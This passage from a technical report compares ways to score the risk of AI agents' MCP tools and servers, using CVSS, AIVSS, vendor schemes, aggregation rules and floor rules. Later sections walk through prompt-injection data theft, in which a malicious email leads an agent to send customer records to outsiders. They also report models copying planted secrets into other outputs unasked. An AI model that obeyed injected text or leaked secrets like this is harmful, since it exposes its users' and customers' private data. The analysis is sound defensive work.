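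PolicyLayer also rates notifications High, because their effect depends on the arguments. That is true, and a notification to a colleague is usually harmless. But nobody can take back a message once someone has read it, so the tool would be Critical under a rule based strictly on reversibility.

The choice of boundary changes how dangerous the whole ecosystem appears. PolicyLayer classes 6.2% of its catalogued tools as Critical and about 14% as either Critical or High. The higher figure is closer to the one-fifth share that Yao and colleagues found with a definition that included sending messages and running commands. PolicyLayer's totals need some caution because the counts for its four levels add up to about 950,000 tools, while it advertises "515,000+" elsewhere.

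Spring AI Playground's *MCP Server Safety* is the most explicit of the three. Spring AI Playground is an application that connects to outside MCP servers and republishes the tools a user selects. It adds points for a tool's labels and converts the total into a level:

| Evidence about the tool | Points |
|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` false or missing | +1 |
| `destructiveHint` true | +2 |
| `openWorldHint` true | +1 |
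| `idempotentHint` true | −1 |
| Changes a remote system | +1, or +2 with administrator powers |
| Sends the user's data | +1 |
| Poor documentation | up to +3 |

A total of 0 gives L1 (Safe), 1 gives L2, 2 gives L3, 3 gives L4, and 4 or more gives L5 (Critical). L0 is reserved for the application's own built-in server. Some findings override the total. For example, a tool whose name begins with `delete_` or `drop_` is always L5.

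The documentation penalty has the opposite effect to Lunar.dev's warning signs, because a tool gets a higher risk score when its developer explains less. That is the safer choice for an unknown tool. However, the penalty measures how little the assessor knows rather than severity or likelihood, so a badly documented lookup can reach the same level as a well-documented tool that changes data. The application waives the penalty for tools from servers that its catalogue marks as trusted.

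The scheme can also go wrong because it uses one number for several kinds of reversibility. Suppose a developer names a tool that empties a table `clear_table`, documents it well and truthfully labels it destructive and idempotent. It gets 1 point for not being read-only, 2 for being destructive and −1 for being idempotent. If no other points apply, the total is 2 and the level is L3 (Moderate). Without the idempotent label, another override would put the tool at L5, so the label lowers it by two levels even though it has no bearing on the first deletion.

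The developer's labels matter a great deal in this scheme. The comparison for `run_query` assumes good documentation and no points for outside contact:

| Scheme | Main basis for the score | Result for `run_query` |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar.dev | action word, category, description, then a model's judgement | depends on the wording and on what the model notices |
| PolicyLayer | reversibility, judged from the tool's definition | High, or Low if classed as reading |
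| Spring AI Playground | labels and documentation | L1 with the developer's label, L5 with a corrected one |

None of the three products bases its tool score on the database account's rights, which in this example determine whether `run_query` can delete anything. The omission is understandable, since these products score thousands of tools without seeing each customer's accounts. A company should therefore treat their scores as a starting point and correct them with its own inventory.

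### What CVSS measures

Security teams might expect to score tools with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale they already have. It runs from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated Critical. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, released the current version in November 2023.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets out two groups of metrics for the base score. The exploitability metrics cover how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what conditions and privileges it needs, and whether a user has to act. The impact metrics cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other systems the attack affects.

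Severity in CVSS therefore includes how easy an attack is, which this reference counts as likelihood. Even so, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. Customers can refine that score with threat metrics, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, and environmental metrics, such as how important the affected system is to them.

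The current version has no simple equation that an assessor could copy. FIRST's working group sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts then compared the sets, and the group ranked the sets with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players from game results. Five members proposed boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the group used the average.

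The group then assigned the ranked sets to the scores available in each band. To score a flaw, a calculator finds the set that matches the flaw's metrics, takes that set's score and adjusts it slightly for the exact values. The resulting score has one decimal place and is based on expert judgement.

CVSS works well when one of the 16 lookups has a SQL injection flaw, because the assessor can describe how an attacker would exploit it. `delete_table` has no flaw, so the exploitability metrics don't apply to it. An assessor who looks up `delete_table` in a list of vulnerabilities will find no score and could easily misread that as a score of 0.

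CVSS scores also leave out some things that matter for tools. Recovery is a supplemental metric, and supplemental metrics never change the score. FIRST excludes financial loss and the number of affected customers from the system.

Parts of CVSS are still useful. The base score is based on the reasonable worst case, much as the assessor rates `run_query` by its worst permitted call. The impact metrics, which cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, also make a good checklist. Deleting the customer table destroys integrity and availability but discloses nothing, while a lookup that returns every customer's address could breach confidentiality without affecting the other two.

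### What AIVSS adds

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its guidance on software security, is developing an extension of CVSS for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, gives the release date of version 0.8 as 19 March 2026. The idea is that an agent can make an ordinary flaw more dangerous, because it can plan, use tools and act without supervision. OWASP starts with the CVSS score of a vulnerability and calculates an uplift:

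uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores for ten properties of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The properties are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, contact with other agents and the ability to modify itself. The tools factor is 0 for read-only tools, 0.5 for a tightly restricted mix of reading and writing, and 1 for broad, powerful tools, which OWASP says include SQL.

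The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The default is 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and will adjust it as organisations report their experience.

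In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that can use internal code-generation tools. The CVSS base score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9. The uplift is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, and with no mitigation the final score is 9.9. The vulnerability is that an outsider can take control of the agent. The tools make the consequences worse, but the score covers the whole attack rather than any one tool.

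The tools factor changes the score little when the underlying flaw is already serious. For example, a flaw with a base score of 8.0, in an agent whose other nine factors add up to 5, has an AIVSS score of 9.0 with read-only tools and 9.2 with unrestricted SQL. Both scores are Critical. More powerful tools can still raise the score through the CVSS impact metrics, but only if the assessor has included everything the agent can reach.

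AIVSS has no procedure for a tool without a flaw, though the formula still works with a base score of 0. With the same nine factors, the default multiplier and no mitigation, an agent with only the 16 lookups would score 4.9, and an agent that could also call `delete_table` would score 5.8. Both scores are Medium, because nine of the ten factors describe the agent and together outweigh the one difference that matters here, the ability to delete a table.

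OWASP recognises that capabilities can be the main problem. In its example, a flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS, and OWASP advises the company to restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy because repairing the code alone would not help much. This is close to the reasoning behind a capability score, but AIVSS still needs a vulnerability to score. A company can use CVSS for flaws in a server's code and AIVSS for flaws that an agent makes worse, but it needs a separate score for what the tools do when they work properly.

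### Scores for the customer-database server

The scores for the customer-database server run from 0 to 100 and measure only how severe a loss or alteration of data would be. They leave out the harm a lookup could do by disclosing customer records.

| Tools | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16 fixed lookups | 5 each | they change nothing |
| 2 tools that add or edit records | 30 each | one call affects one record, and the server saves the old version |
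| `delete_table` | 95 | one call removes a whole table, and only a backup can restore it |
| `run_query` | 95 | with the current account, it can remove the same table |

Strictly, a tool that changes nothing should score 0 for severity. The score of 5 allows for something the assessor may have missed in the code, since the lookups share an account that can delete tables. This mixes a little likelihood into the severity score. An assessor who wants the scale to measure only severity could use 0 and record the doubt separately.

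The editing tools get 30 because the damage is small and the company can repair it once somebody notices it. Without the saved versions, 50 or 60 would be more reasonable. A tool that could edit every record in one call should score higher still, perhaps close to `delete_table`.

`delete_table` scores 95 rather than 100 because a backup would recover most of the table. Scores above 95 are for tools that could also destroy the backups or take over the machine. If the company had no backups, `delete_table` would score 100.

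`run_query` scores 95, but it would have scored 5 on the same server if the assessor had accepted the developer's label. The score should arguably be even higher, because a SQL statement can quietly alter thousands of records, and the company may not notice until its backups also contain the wrong values. The example keeps the two tools equal because the difference between 95 and 97 would not affect any decision. With a read-only account, `run_query` would score 5.

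All these numbers are judgements. Another assessor could give the editing tools 20 or 40 and defend it just as well, and how closely assessors agree needs to be tested. The order of the scores is much easier to defend than the distances between them. Scoring a deletion at 95 does not mean it is 19 times as bad as something scored at 5. OWASP likewise says of AIVSS that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0.

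An assessor can test whether a disputed number matters by changing it and checking whether the decision changes. If the company requires approval for every tool that scores above 50, the editing tools can score 20 or 40 with the same result. If the threshold is 35, a score of 40 means employees see a prompt each time an agent corrects a customer's phone number, and a score of 20 means they don't. The company should then settle the number by discussing those edits and the harm a wrong one would do.

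## Combining tool scores into a server score

Someone deciding whether to admit the customer-database server may want one score for it instead of 20. Averaging the tool scores understates the risk from the dangerous tools, because each harmless tool lowers the average. Taking the maximum always reflects the worst tool, but it doesn't show how many others are just as bad.

### Four rules applied to one server

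The server has 16 lookups that score 5 each, two editing tools that score 30 each, and `delete_table` and `run_query`, which score 95 each. The sum is:

16 × 5 + 2 × 30 + 2 × 95 = 330

Dividing by the 20 tools gives a mean of 16.5. The root mean square is an average that gives more weight to high scores. To calculate it, the assessor squares every score, takes the mean of the squares and then takes the square root:

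√((16 × 5² + 2 × 30² + 2 × 95²) ÷ 20) = √1,012.5 ≈ 31.8

The maximum is 95.

Suppose the developer now adds 20 read-only lookups that score 5 each and changes nothing else. The table shows how this affects the server score under each rule. The last column is for a different server with 66 such lookups and no other tools.

| Rule | Original 20 tools | With 20 more lookups | 66 lookups only |
|---|---|---|---|
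| Sum | 330 | 430 | 330 |
| Mean | 16.5 | 10.75 | 5 |
| Root mean square | 31.8 | 22.8 | 5 |
| Maximum | 95 | 95 | 5 |

The larger server can do everything the original could, including deleting the customer table. Yet the mean of its tool scores is 35% lower and their root mean square is 28% lower, an effect called dilution.

### Why averages mislead

Attackers don't choose tools at random, so the mean, which treats every tool as equally likely to cause harm, is not a fair summary of a server's risk. In the notes server experiment by Yao and colleagues, the planted text contained an instruction to delete, and that instruction would have been the same if the server had offered 20 more ways to list notes.

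Extra lookups can make a server safer if the model uses them instead of writing its own SQL, because it then calls `run_query` less often and has fewer chances to get a statement wrong. But the mean tool score falls by the same amount even if nobody uses the new lookups, so a lower mean is not evidence that they made the server safer.

Dilution also gives publishers an easy way to improve their scores. If a company admitted any server with a mean below 10, the developer of the customer-database server could get it admitted by adding 27 lookups, which would bring the mean to 9.9. A developer could also lower the mean by accident, for example by replacing one general lookup with several narrower ones.

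The root mean square starts higher than the mean, but adding harmless tools still lowers it because it also divides by the number of tools. A higher power only slows this decline. If the assessor averaged the tenth powers of the scores and took the tenth root, the result would be about 75 for the original server and 70 for the larger one. As the power increases, the result approaches the maximum score, which harmless tools can't lower.

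Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists monotonicity among the properties that a reasonable measure of risk should have: a greater risk never gets a lower score than a smaller one. The server with 40 tools is at least as dangerous as the one with 20, unless the new lookups replace riskier calls. The sum and the maximum preserve that order, while the mean and the root mean square reverse it.

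### When a sum is right

Summing the tool scores avoids dilution, but it can give servers with very different risks the same score. The server that can delete the customer table and the server with 66 read-only lookups both total 330. A company that sorted servers by their sums would rank them equally, although only the first can cause a serious loss by changing data.

The sum also depends on how the developer divides the work between tools. A single tool that can delete customers, orders and invoices might score 95. If the developer split it into three tools, one for each type of record, and each scored 95, the total would be 285, even though an agent could do the same damage.

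Addition makes sense when the numbers measure a real quantity, such as hours or money. For expected loss, the company multiplies the number of calls to each tool by the chance of harm per call and by the cost of that harm, and then adds the results:

expected loss = sum over all tools of (calls × chance of harm per call × cost)

With invented figures for one month, the calculation for the customer-database server could look like this:

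| Tools | Calls | Chance of harm per call | Cost each time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 lookups together | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 2 editing tools together | 500 | 1 in 200 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| `delete_table` | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 40 hours | 12 minutes |
| `run_query` | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 40 hours | 480 minutes |

The total is 607 minutes, or about ten hours, a month. `run_query` accounts for 79% of it and for 40 times as many minutes as `delete_table`, because employees' questions lead to far more calls. Many small failures can also outweigh one rare disaster. The lookups in this table account for more time than `delete_table`, and the comparison is meaningful here because both figures are in minutes.

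The calculation also handles new lookups correctly. If nobody uses them, the total stays at 607 minutes. If they replace half the calls to `run_query`, the expected loss from that tool falls by 240 minutes and the loss from lookups rises by 10, so the total falls to 377.

Expected losses add up even when one attacker causes several of them, as long as nobody counts the same loss twice. If an agent deletes the customer table with `delete_table`, it can't delete the same table again through `run_query`, so adding 95 and 95 counts that loss twice. Krisper's list also includes subadditivity, which means that two risks together should score no more than the sum of their separate scores, and less if they overlap.

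An expected loss can still understate a disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million hours has the same expected loss as the certain loss of one hour, but only the first could close the company. Krisper recommends using ranges and probability distributions, so that a company can decide, for example, how large a loss it would tolerate at a probability of 10%.

The main obstacle is finding the figures. A company that has run a server for a year could count the calls in its logs and estimate how often they went wrong. Someone assessing a new server has neither figure, so most server scores start from levels or points instead.

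### Why levels do not add up

Levels such as Low, Medium and High form an ordinal scale, which shows that High is worse than Medium but not by how much. Krisper points out that few people would try to multiply the words "high risk" by "moderate impact", yet doing so seems reasonable once someone replaces the words with 3 and 2.

The choice of numbers can reverse a ranking. Krisper shows several ways to number five levels from Very Low to Very High, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Take two hypothetical servers with four tools each:

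| Tools on the server | Sum with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Sum with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| one Very High, three Very Low | 8 | 19 |
| four Medium | 12 | 16 |

The server with four Medium tools scores worse with the first numbering, but the other server scores worse with the second. Both numberings keep the levels in the right order, so we can't tell from the levels which ranking is correct. Taking the maximum gives the same ranking with either numbering because it uses only the order.

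The same objection applies to the scores for the customer-database server, since the distances between them are also judgements. If another assessor gave the editing tools 20 or 40 instead of 30, the server's mean would be 15.5 or 17.5, but its maximum would still be 95.

Sorting risks into levels can rank them wrongly even before any scores are added together. Krisper retells an example by Anthony Cox and colleagues that uses the risk matrix in MIL-STD-882C, a US military standard. The matrix is a table that combines a frequency level and a severity level into an overall rating. In the example, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but each one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated Medium and the second High. The first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the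 second.

However, a formula can break these rules and still be useful. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) examined version 3 of CVSS, the version before the current one. Its equation turned ordered categories into numbers, such as 0.62 for an attack from an adjacent network, and raised one term to the 15th power. Critics objected that the specification justified neither the numbers nor the equation. Mell and colleagues agree that such mathematics is invalid in most cases, but consider it acceptable if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities.

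Mell and colleagues also tested the equation with twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS. The experts compared 66 types of vulnerability, which cover 90% of the entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers combined the experts' judgements and looked for the set of scores closest to the CVSS scores that agreed with all of them. The CVSS scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, on a scale of 10. All but one of the 66 types were in the right severity band.

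The test shows that the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinions, which may differ from the harm that attackers cause. The test also leaves out 2,430 other combinations that the equation can score. Still, it is a better reason to trust a ranking than the equation alone. A similar test for tool servers would compare the formula's ranking of whole servers, including mixed ones, with a ranking by experts.

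Without such a test, small choices in a formula can change the outcome. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a platform that scores individual threats to MCP systems, not servers. By default, the platform adds four weighted factors to get a base score between 0 and 1, applies multipliers for threats typical of agents, and converts the result to a 10-point scale. A threat with a base score of 0.6 gets 6.9 (Medium) with the 1.15 multiplier for attacks that chain several tools, but 7.2 (High) with the 1.20 multiplier for attacks on the model's interpretation of text. Organisations can also change the weights or replace the formula, so two organisations using the same platform could rate the same threat differently.

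The bands that turn a number back into a level cause a related problem. In *scoring.rs*, the scoring code of the open-source scanner cc_audit, a critical finding has a weight of 40, a high one 20, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. The code rates scores from 26 to 50 as Medium. If the weights are simply added, a server whose only finding is critical scores 40 and is rated Medium, the same as a server with eight low findings.

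### A weighted sum in practice

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present mcp-sec-audit, a program for checking MCP servers before a company deploys them. All three had also worked on the study that applied DREAD to MCP. The program looks for capabilities such as writing files, running commands and opening network connections, by searching Python code and tool descriptions for typical patterns or by running the server in a sandbox, sending it malicious input and monitoring its behavior.

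The program assigns a confidence value to whether the server has each capability. It weights each value by the capability's severity, then adds the results to get a score out of 100 and a level from LOW to CRITICAL. A server with one very dangerous capability gets points only for that capability, even when the confidence is at its maximum.

In the largest test, mcp-sec-audit examined 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of tool-poisoning attacks built on 45 real servers. It detected at least one risky capability in 367 samples (74.7%), and the other 124 had no explicit signs of one in their data. But it rated 92.3% of all samples LOW and the rest MEDIUM. The average score was 9.96 and the highest was 49.05.

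Missed attacks explain only part of this result, because the program also gave its lowest level to most of the samples in which it found something risky. The percentages correspond to 453 LOW and 38 MEDIUM samples out of 491. Even if all 124 undetected samples were LOW, 329 of the 367 detected samples (about 90%) were also LOW.

A likely reason is the way the program adds points. It found 663 capabilities in the 367 detected samples, fewer than two per sample, so there was little to add up. In a separate test, a malicious tool written for the test could run commands, use files and access the network. The program found all three and rated the tool MEDIUM, with a score of 42.5.

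The samples behind the MCPTox result are individual poisoned tools, not whole servers with many harmless tools around a dangerous one, so the result does not measure dilution. A poisoned tool may also have few capabilities of its own and still do harm, because its hidden instructions can get the model to misuse another tool. A low score for its capabilities may therefore be accurate, but a company would be wrong to take the level LOW as a sign that the tool is safe to install.

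Huang and colleagues also tested nine whole servers that their developers had made vulnerable on purpose. The code search detected both servers written in Python but gave all seven JavaScript servers a score of 0.0, because it can't analyse that language. A reader who sees only the number could mistake an unexamined server for a harmless one. Any server score has this problem if the assessor enters 0 for unchecked tools.

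The sandbox test detected all nine servers. The highest score was 65.3, rated HIGH, for a server that executes whatever code it receives. Five others each scored 60.7, although their problems ranged from outdated packages to a name that imitates another server's. So the scores barely distinguished these five from the server that runs arbitrary code.

For automatic checks during development, Huang and colleagues suggest failing a build if the level is CRITICAL. None of the tests they report reached that level, so the server that runs arbitrary code and every MCPTox sample would have passed. A company could instead block a build because of a single finding. The program already lists each capability separately, and in one of the paper's scenarios it gives the ability to read files its own rating of HIGH.

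### A root mean square in practice

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, scored servers on a larger scale. They collected 222 GitHub repositories that contain MCP servers written in Python and have more than 100 stars. They then searched the code for known types of weakness, such as missing authorisation or SQL injection, and found at least one in 191 repositories, with 15,962 findings in 51 classes overall.

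Kumar and colleagues base the score for each class of weakness on likelihood times impact. For likelihood, they multiply three numbers from public catalogues of weaknesses and attacks: how likely an attack is, how likely attackers are to exploit the weakness, and at how many stages of development it can arise. For impact, they multiply the typical severity by the number of possible consequences. Some of the numbers stand for words such as "High", so Krisper's objection to multiplying levels applies here.

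The catalogue lacks a likelihood of exploitation for 76.4% of its weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues fill such gaps with the likelihood of attack, so the product includes the same judgement twice.

They combine the findings for a repository with this formula:

repository score = root mean square of the finding scores × log₁₀(number of findings + 1)

The root mean square gives more weight to severe findings, and the logarithm lets the number of findings affect the score without dominating it. The multiplier is 1 for 9 findings, 2 for 99 and 3 for 999.

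Kumar and colleagues designed the formula to score flaws, but an assessor could try it on the customer-database server by treating each tool score as a finding. The original server would get 31.8 × 1.32, or 42.1. With 20 more lookups it would get 22.8 × 1.61, or 36.7. The multiplier rises by 22%, too little to offset the 28% fall in the root mean square.

The formula can also dilute the effect of the flaws it was designed to score. In the study, SQL injection scores 83.3, while a weakness that lets outsiders use a server as an unintended go-between scores 5.0. A repository with ten findings of SQL injection alone would score 86.7 before any rescaling. Adding ten findings of the go-between weakness would lower the score to 78.0, and fixing them would raise it again, so the developer would get a worse score for improving the code.

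Kumar and colleagues take the logarithm of each repository's score so that a few extreme scores don't push the rest together near zero, then rescale the results to run from 0 to 100. They divide this range into five equal bands. Of the 191 repositories with findings, 47.6% are High, 18.3% are Very High, and only one (0.5%) is Very Low.

These bands compare the repositories with each other. The lowest repository in the sample always gets 0 and the highest always gets 100, so at least one is always Very Low and one Very High. Removing the highest one would raise most of the other scores without any change to the code. The study therefore shows that weaknesses are common, but not that two-thirds of the servers exceed a fixed level of danger.

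More basically, the score covers only flaws in the code. If the customer-database server had no flaws, it would be among the repositories that got no score, even though it offers `delete_table`. Kumar and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that the real impact of the go-between weakness, which is behind many prompt injections, depends on what tools and resources a server can reach, and that their catalogue-based scores may not capture this.

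Perhaps their most informative result is a chart that plots the two parts of the formula separately, with the number of findings on one axis and the root mean square on the other. Most repositories have a root mean square of around 30, whether they have few findings or many. A smaller group has much higher values with only a moderate number of findings. A company could use the chart to tell a server with a few severe flaws from one with many minor ones, which it couldn't do from the combined score.

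### The case for one number

Despite these problems, anyone dealing with thousands of servers needs a way to sort them. Kumar and colleagues point out that developers now publish too many servers to audit manually. The census by Trofimov and Novikov found 18,688 in the official registry alone. A security team that can examine only 50 of them can't choose which 50 by reading a detailed report on every server.

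A score used to rank servers for review can be wrong about individual servers and still help, as long as the dangerous ones tend to appear near the top. Averaging the tool scores is still a poor choice because it consistently moves large servers with many lookup tools and a few destructive ones down the list. Reviewers are most likely to overlook dangerous tools on those servers.

The maximum is a better basis for sorting. Harness, a software company, uses a similar rule for individual tools in its security product Traceable. Issues with an MCP tool contribute to the likelihood part of its risk score. If a tool has several issues, Traceable uses the highest applicable severity, so low-severity issues can't offset a critical one.

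Sorting servers by their maximum tool score produces many ties, since every server with a tool like `delete_table` would get about 95. The team can break some ties by sorting first by highest level, then by the number of tools at that level, and then by the number at the next level down. This avoids adding or multiplying levels. Among thousands of servers, many ties will remain, and the team has to settle those on other grounds, such as how many employees have asked for each server.

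### The maximum with counts or a profile

The maximum ignores how many high-risk tools a server has. A server with one tool scored at 95 gets the same score as a server with 15 such tools, although the second may be able to destroy data in 15 different systems. Removing 14 of those tools would not improve the score. The maximum is also sensitive to mistakes, since an assessor who scores one tool too high can put a harmless server at the top of the list.

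The opposite mistake, scoring a tool too low, can stay hidden. If the assessor had accepted the read-only label on `run_query` and given it 5, the maximum for the customer-database server would still be 95 because of `delete_table`. If the company then disabled `delete_table`, the maximum would fall to 30, even though the agent could still delete tables through `run_query`. With the correct tool scores, the maximum would stay at 95, and the company could see that disabling one tool was not enough.

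An easy improvement is to report the number of tools at each level next to the maximum. Suppose the company calls scores from 80 upwards critical, 50 to 79 high, 20 to 49 medium and anything lower low:

| Server | Maximum | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 tools | 95 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| With 20 more lookups | 95 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 36 |
| 66 lookups only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

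The extra lookups now change only the last column, as they should. The reader can also see that there are two critical tools, so anyone who knows only about `delete_table` will ask about the other. The counts still depend on how the developer divides the work between tools, but splitting a destructive tool into three can't change the maximum.

If the decision concerns only one server, the assessor can provide a full profile that lists every tool with its score and the reason for it. The profile can also show different kinds of harm separately. Stanford's *Comprehensive Cybersecurity Risk Index (CCRI)* similarly rates each security finding from 1 to 10 for severity, ease of exploitation, business impact, exposure and effort to fix, and displays the five ratings in a radar chart next to the overall score.

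A profile of the customer-database server could have separate lines for deleting data, disclosing data, sending messages, running programs and known flaws in the code. The deletion line would show 95, and the disclosure line would be blank because the example's scores don't cover that harm. The blank matters because the 66 lookups, which score at most 5, might still be able to disclose every customer's address. A reader who saw only the single number could easily miss that.

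However, a profile doesn't rank servers, so a reviewer who worries most about deletion may order the same two servers differently from one who worries most about disclosure. A profile also takes longer to read, though one for a server with 20 tools needs only a page. A security team could use the maximum and the counts to choose which servers to examine, then write full profiles for those.

All these methods start from separate tool scores, so they miss a danger that arises only when an agent uses two tools together.

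### Floor rules

A floor rule sets a minimum score for any server with a particular dangerous capability. For example, a company could give a server at least 80 if any of its tools can destroy data that only a backup would restore. The customer-database server would then get 80 even if the company used the mean for everything else, and adding 20 more lookups would not change that. The server with only lookups would stay at 5.

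A floor has some advantages over the plain maximum. The company can add one to a scoring product it already uses without replacing the formula. It can also explain the result in one sentence by naming the capability that triggered the floor. And a floor can account for facts about the whole server, such as whether it accepts requests without a login.

Spring AI Playground has floors of this last type. The application gives an outside server points for its network location, its login method, how far the application trusts the source, and its documentation. It normally adds these points and converts the total into a level, as it does for tools. But it assigns L5 (Critical) regardless of the total if a remote server needs no login and either can write data or has a user-entered address that matches nothing in the application's catalogue. Permissions with names such as "admin" also trigger L5.

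Spring AI Playground rates a tool in its context by combining the tool's result with the server's. If either has triggered a floor, the application uses the higher of the two levels, so a reputable server can't lower the level of a tool called `delete_table`. If neither has, it adds the two totals.

That addition can also hide the difference between tools in another way. Suppose the company runs the customer-database server on its private network, protects it with an API key, and enters the address by hand. The private network adds 1 point, the key 1 and the unfamiliar address 2. Those 4 points are enough for L5, so all 16 lookups reach the same level as `delete_table`, even if their own totals are 0. Nobody would overlook the deletion, but the company could no longer use the levels to decide which tools to enable.

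A floor can also become less useful if it applies to too many servers. In Stein's collection, 58% of the servers had at least one action tool, so a floor for every server that can change anything would give most of them the same minimum and do little to help the company decide which to examine first. A floor for tools that can cause an irreversible loss would be more selective. PolicyLayer's Critical level, which covers deletions and payments, includes only 6.2% of its catalogued tools, although the share of servers with at least one such tool must be higher unless those tools are heavily concentrated in a few servers.

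How the company detects the capability matters as much as where it sets the floor. A rule that matches tool names beginning with `delete_` would catch `delete_table`. If the developer removed that tool and kept `run_query` with its read-only label, the rule would match nothing, although the agent could still delete tables. A better rule for this server would apply the floor whenever the database account can delete tables and any tool accepts free SQL, regardless of the tool's name.

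## When harmless tools become dangerous together

Suppose the company acts on the high scores for the customer-database server. It disables `delete_table` and the two editing tools, and it gives the server a read-only database account. `run_query` now scores 5, like the lookups, so the server's highest tool score falls from 95 to 5. But the agent can still read every customer's address, and if another server lets it send messages, it could send those addresses to a stranger.

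The scores don't reflect this, partly because they cover only the loss or alteration of data. A disclosure score for each tool would help, but the assessor would struggle to choose one for `run_query` because the harm a query can do depends on the agent's other tools. A query that returns addresses to an authorised employee does not, by itself, disclose them to anyone else.

### Three conditions for data theft

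Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", bases this on the model's inability to tell reliably whose instructions it is reading. This kind of theft fails if any one condition is missing, because then the agent has nothing worth stealing, the outsider can't reach the model, or the data has no way out.

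The third condition is easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can pass information to an outsider, even if the request only loads an image. A tool that fetches web pages can therefore meet both the second and third conditions, although its developer could reasonably label it read-only.

A single server can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is the GitHub server, which could read public issues written by strangers and copy private material into public repositories. He notes that vendors usually fixed such problems in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave. When users combine tools from several sources, no single vendor can do that.

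### One session, step by step

Suppose the agent has three servers: the customer-database server with its read-only account, an email server with a `read_email` tool, and a messaging server with a `send_message` tool. An employee asks the agent to go through the morning's email and answer questions about orders.

1. `read_email` returns text written by people outside the company. The text enters the model's context, which is everything the model has in front of it as it works.
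2. The model writes a query, and `run_query` returns customer records into the same context.
3. The model writes the recipient and the body for `send_message`. Both are free text, so they can contain anything from the context.

Normally, the model sends the message to the customer who asked and describes that customer's order. If the model follows malicious instructions in an email, it may send other customers' records to somebody else. In both cases, the same three tools run in the same order and work as designed. Making the account read-only doesn't prevent the theft, because records can be stolen without being changed.

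*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a similar case, reported by Snyk Labs, in which one server fetched web pages and another could read local files. Each action looked valid by itself, and the harm was visible only in the whole sequence.

Data can also end up in the wrong place without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office tasks on eight trustworthy servers and planted fake passwords and keys in the data. They searched for those exact strings in what the models wrote elsewhere. Even in tasks that didn't require copying a secret, such as writing a summary, the models did so in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model.

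Whether secrets were copied depended more on the route the data took than on the model. GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 74.4% of runs when it moved material from a browser to local storage, a figure that includes tasks that called for exact copying. It never copied secrets it came across while doing something else. Many of the copies went to local files, so not all of them were leaks to outsiders, but they put secrets where more people or programs may be able to read them.

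### Why a server's own score is incomplete

According to the Model Context Protocol blog, this risk is a property of the session (one run of the agent with a shared context) because users routinely combine tools from several servers. An assessor cannot judge whether an email search tool is safe without knowing what else the agent can do.

*AgentRFC* (2026) reports a similar result for the protocols that connect agents. It combined formal models of several protocols and found 20 violations of security rules, none of which could be found by analysing the protocols one at a time.

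A score for one server still has some value. `delete_table` can destroy the customer table in any session. Adding `read_email` mainly makes that more likely, by giving outsiders a way to influence the model. The loss would be no larger, so the highest tool score already reflects its severity. Data theft is different because combined tools can cause a severe loss that no single tool could.

An assessor who sees only one server can at least record which of the three conditions it meets. For the customer-database server, the assessor might note that it supplies private data and should be reassessed if the agent can also read outside text and send data out. The company can complete the assessment once it knows which other servers the agent uses.

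The list also has to include tools built into the host. The Model Context Protocol blog describes a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The code tool was the critical part, and it would have been just as dangerous if it had come with the host.

### How many servers have the parts

*Parasites in the Toolchain*, the 2025 study of 1,360 servers, counted tools in three classes that closely match Willison's conditions. External ingestion tools fetch text that an outsider may control, privacy access tools read sensitive local or personal data, and network access tools send arbitrary text to an outside address.

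A language model classified the tools by their descriptions and schemas, and three reviewers checked the results, settling disagreements by majority vote. The researchers then had a real host call the candidate tools and checked the logs to see whether each one worked as expected. Based on their descriptions, 5,666 tools seemed relevant, but the live tests confirmed only 1,062, or 8.7% of all tools in the study.

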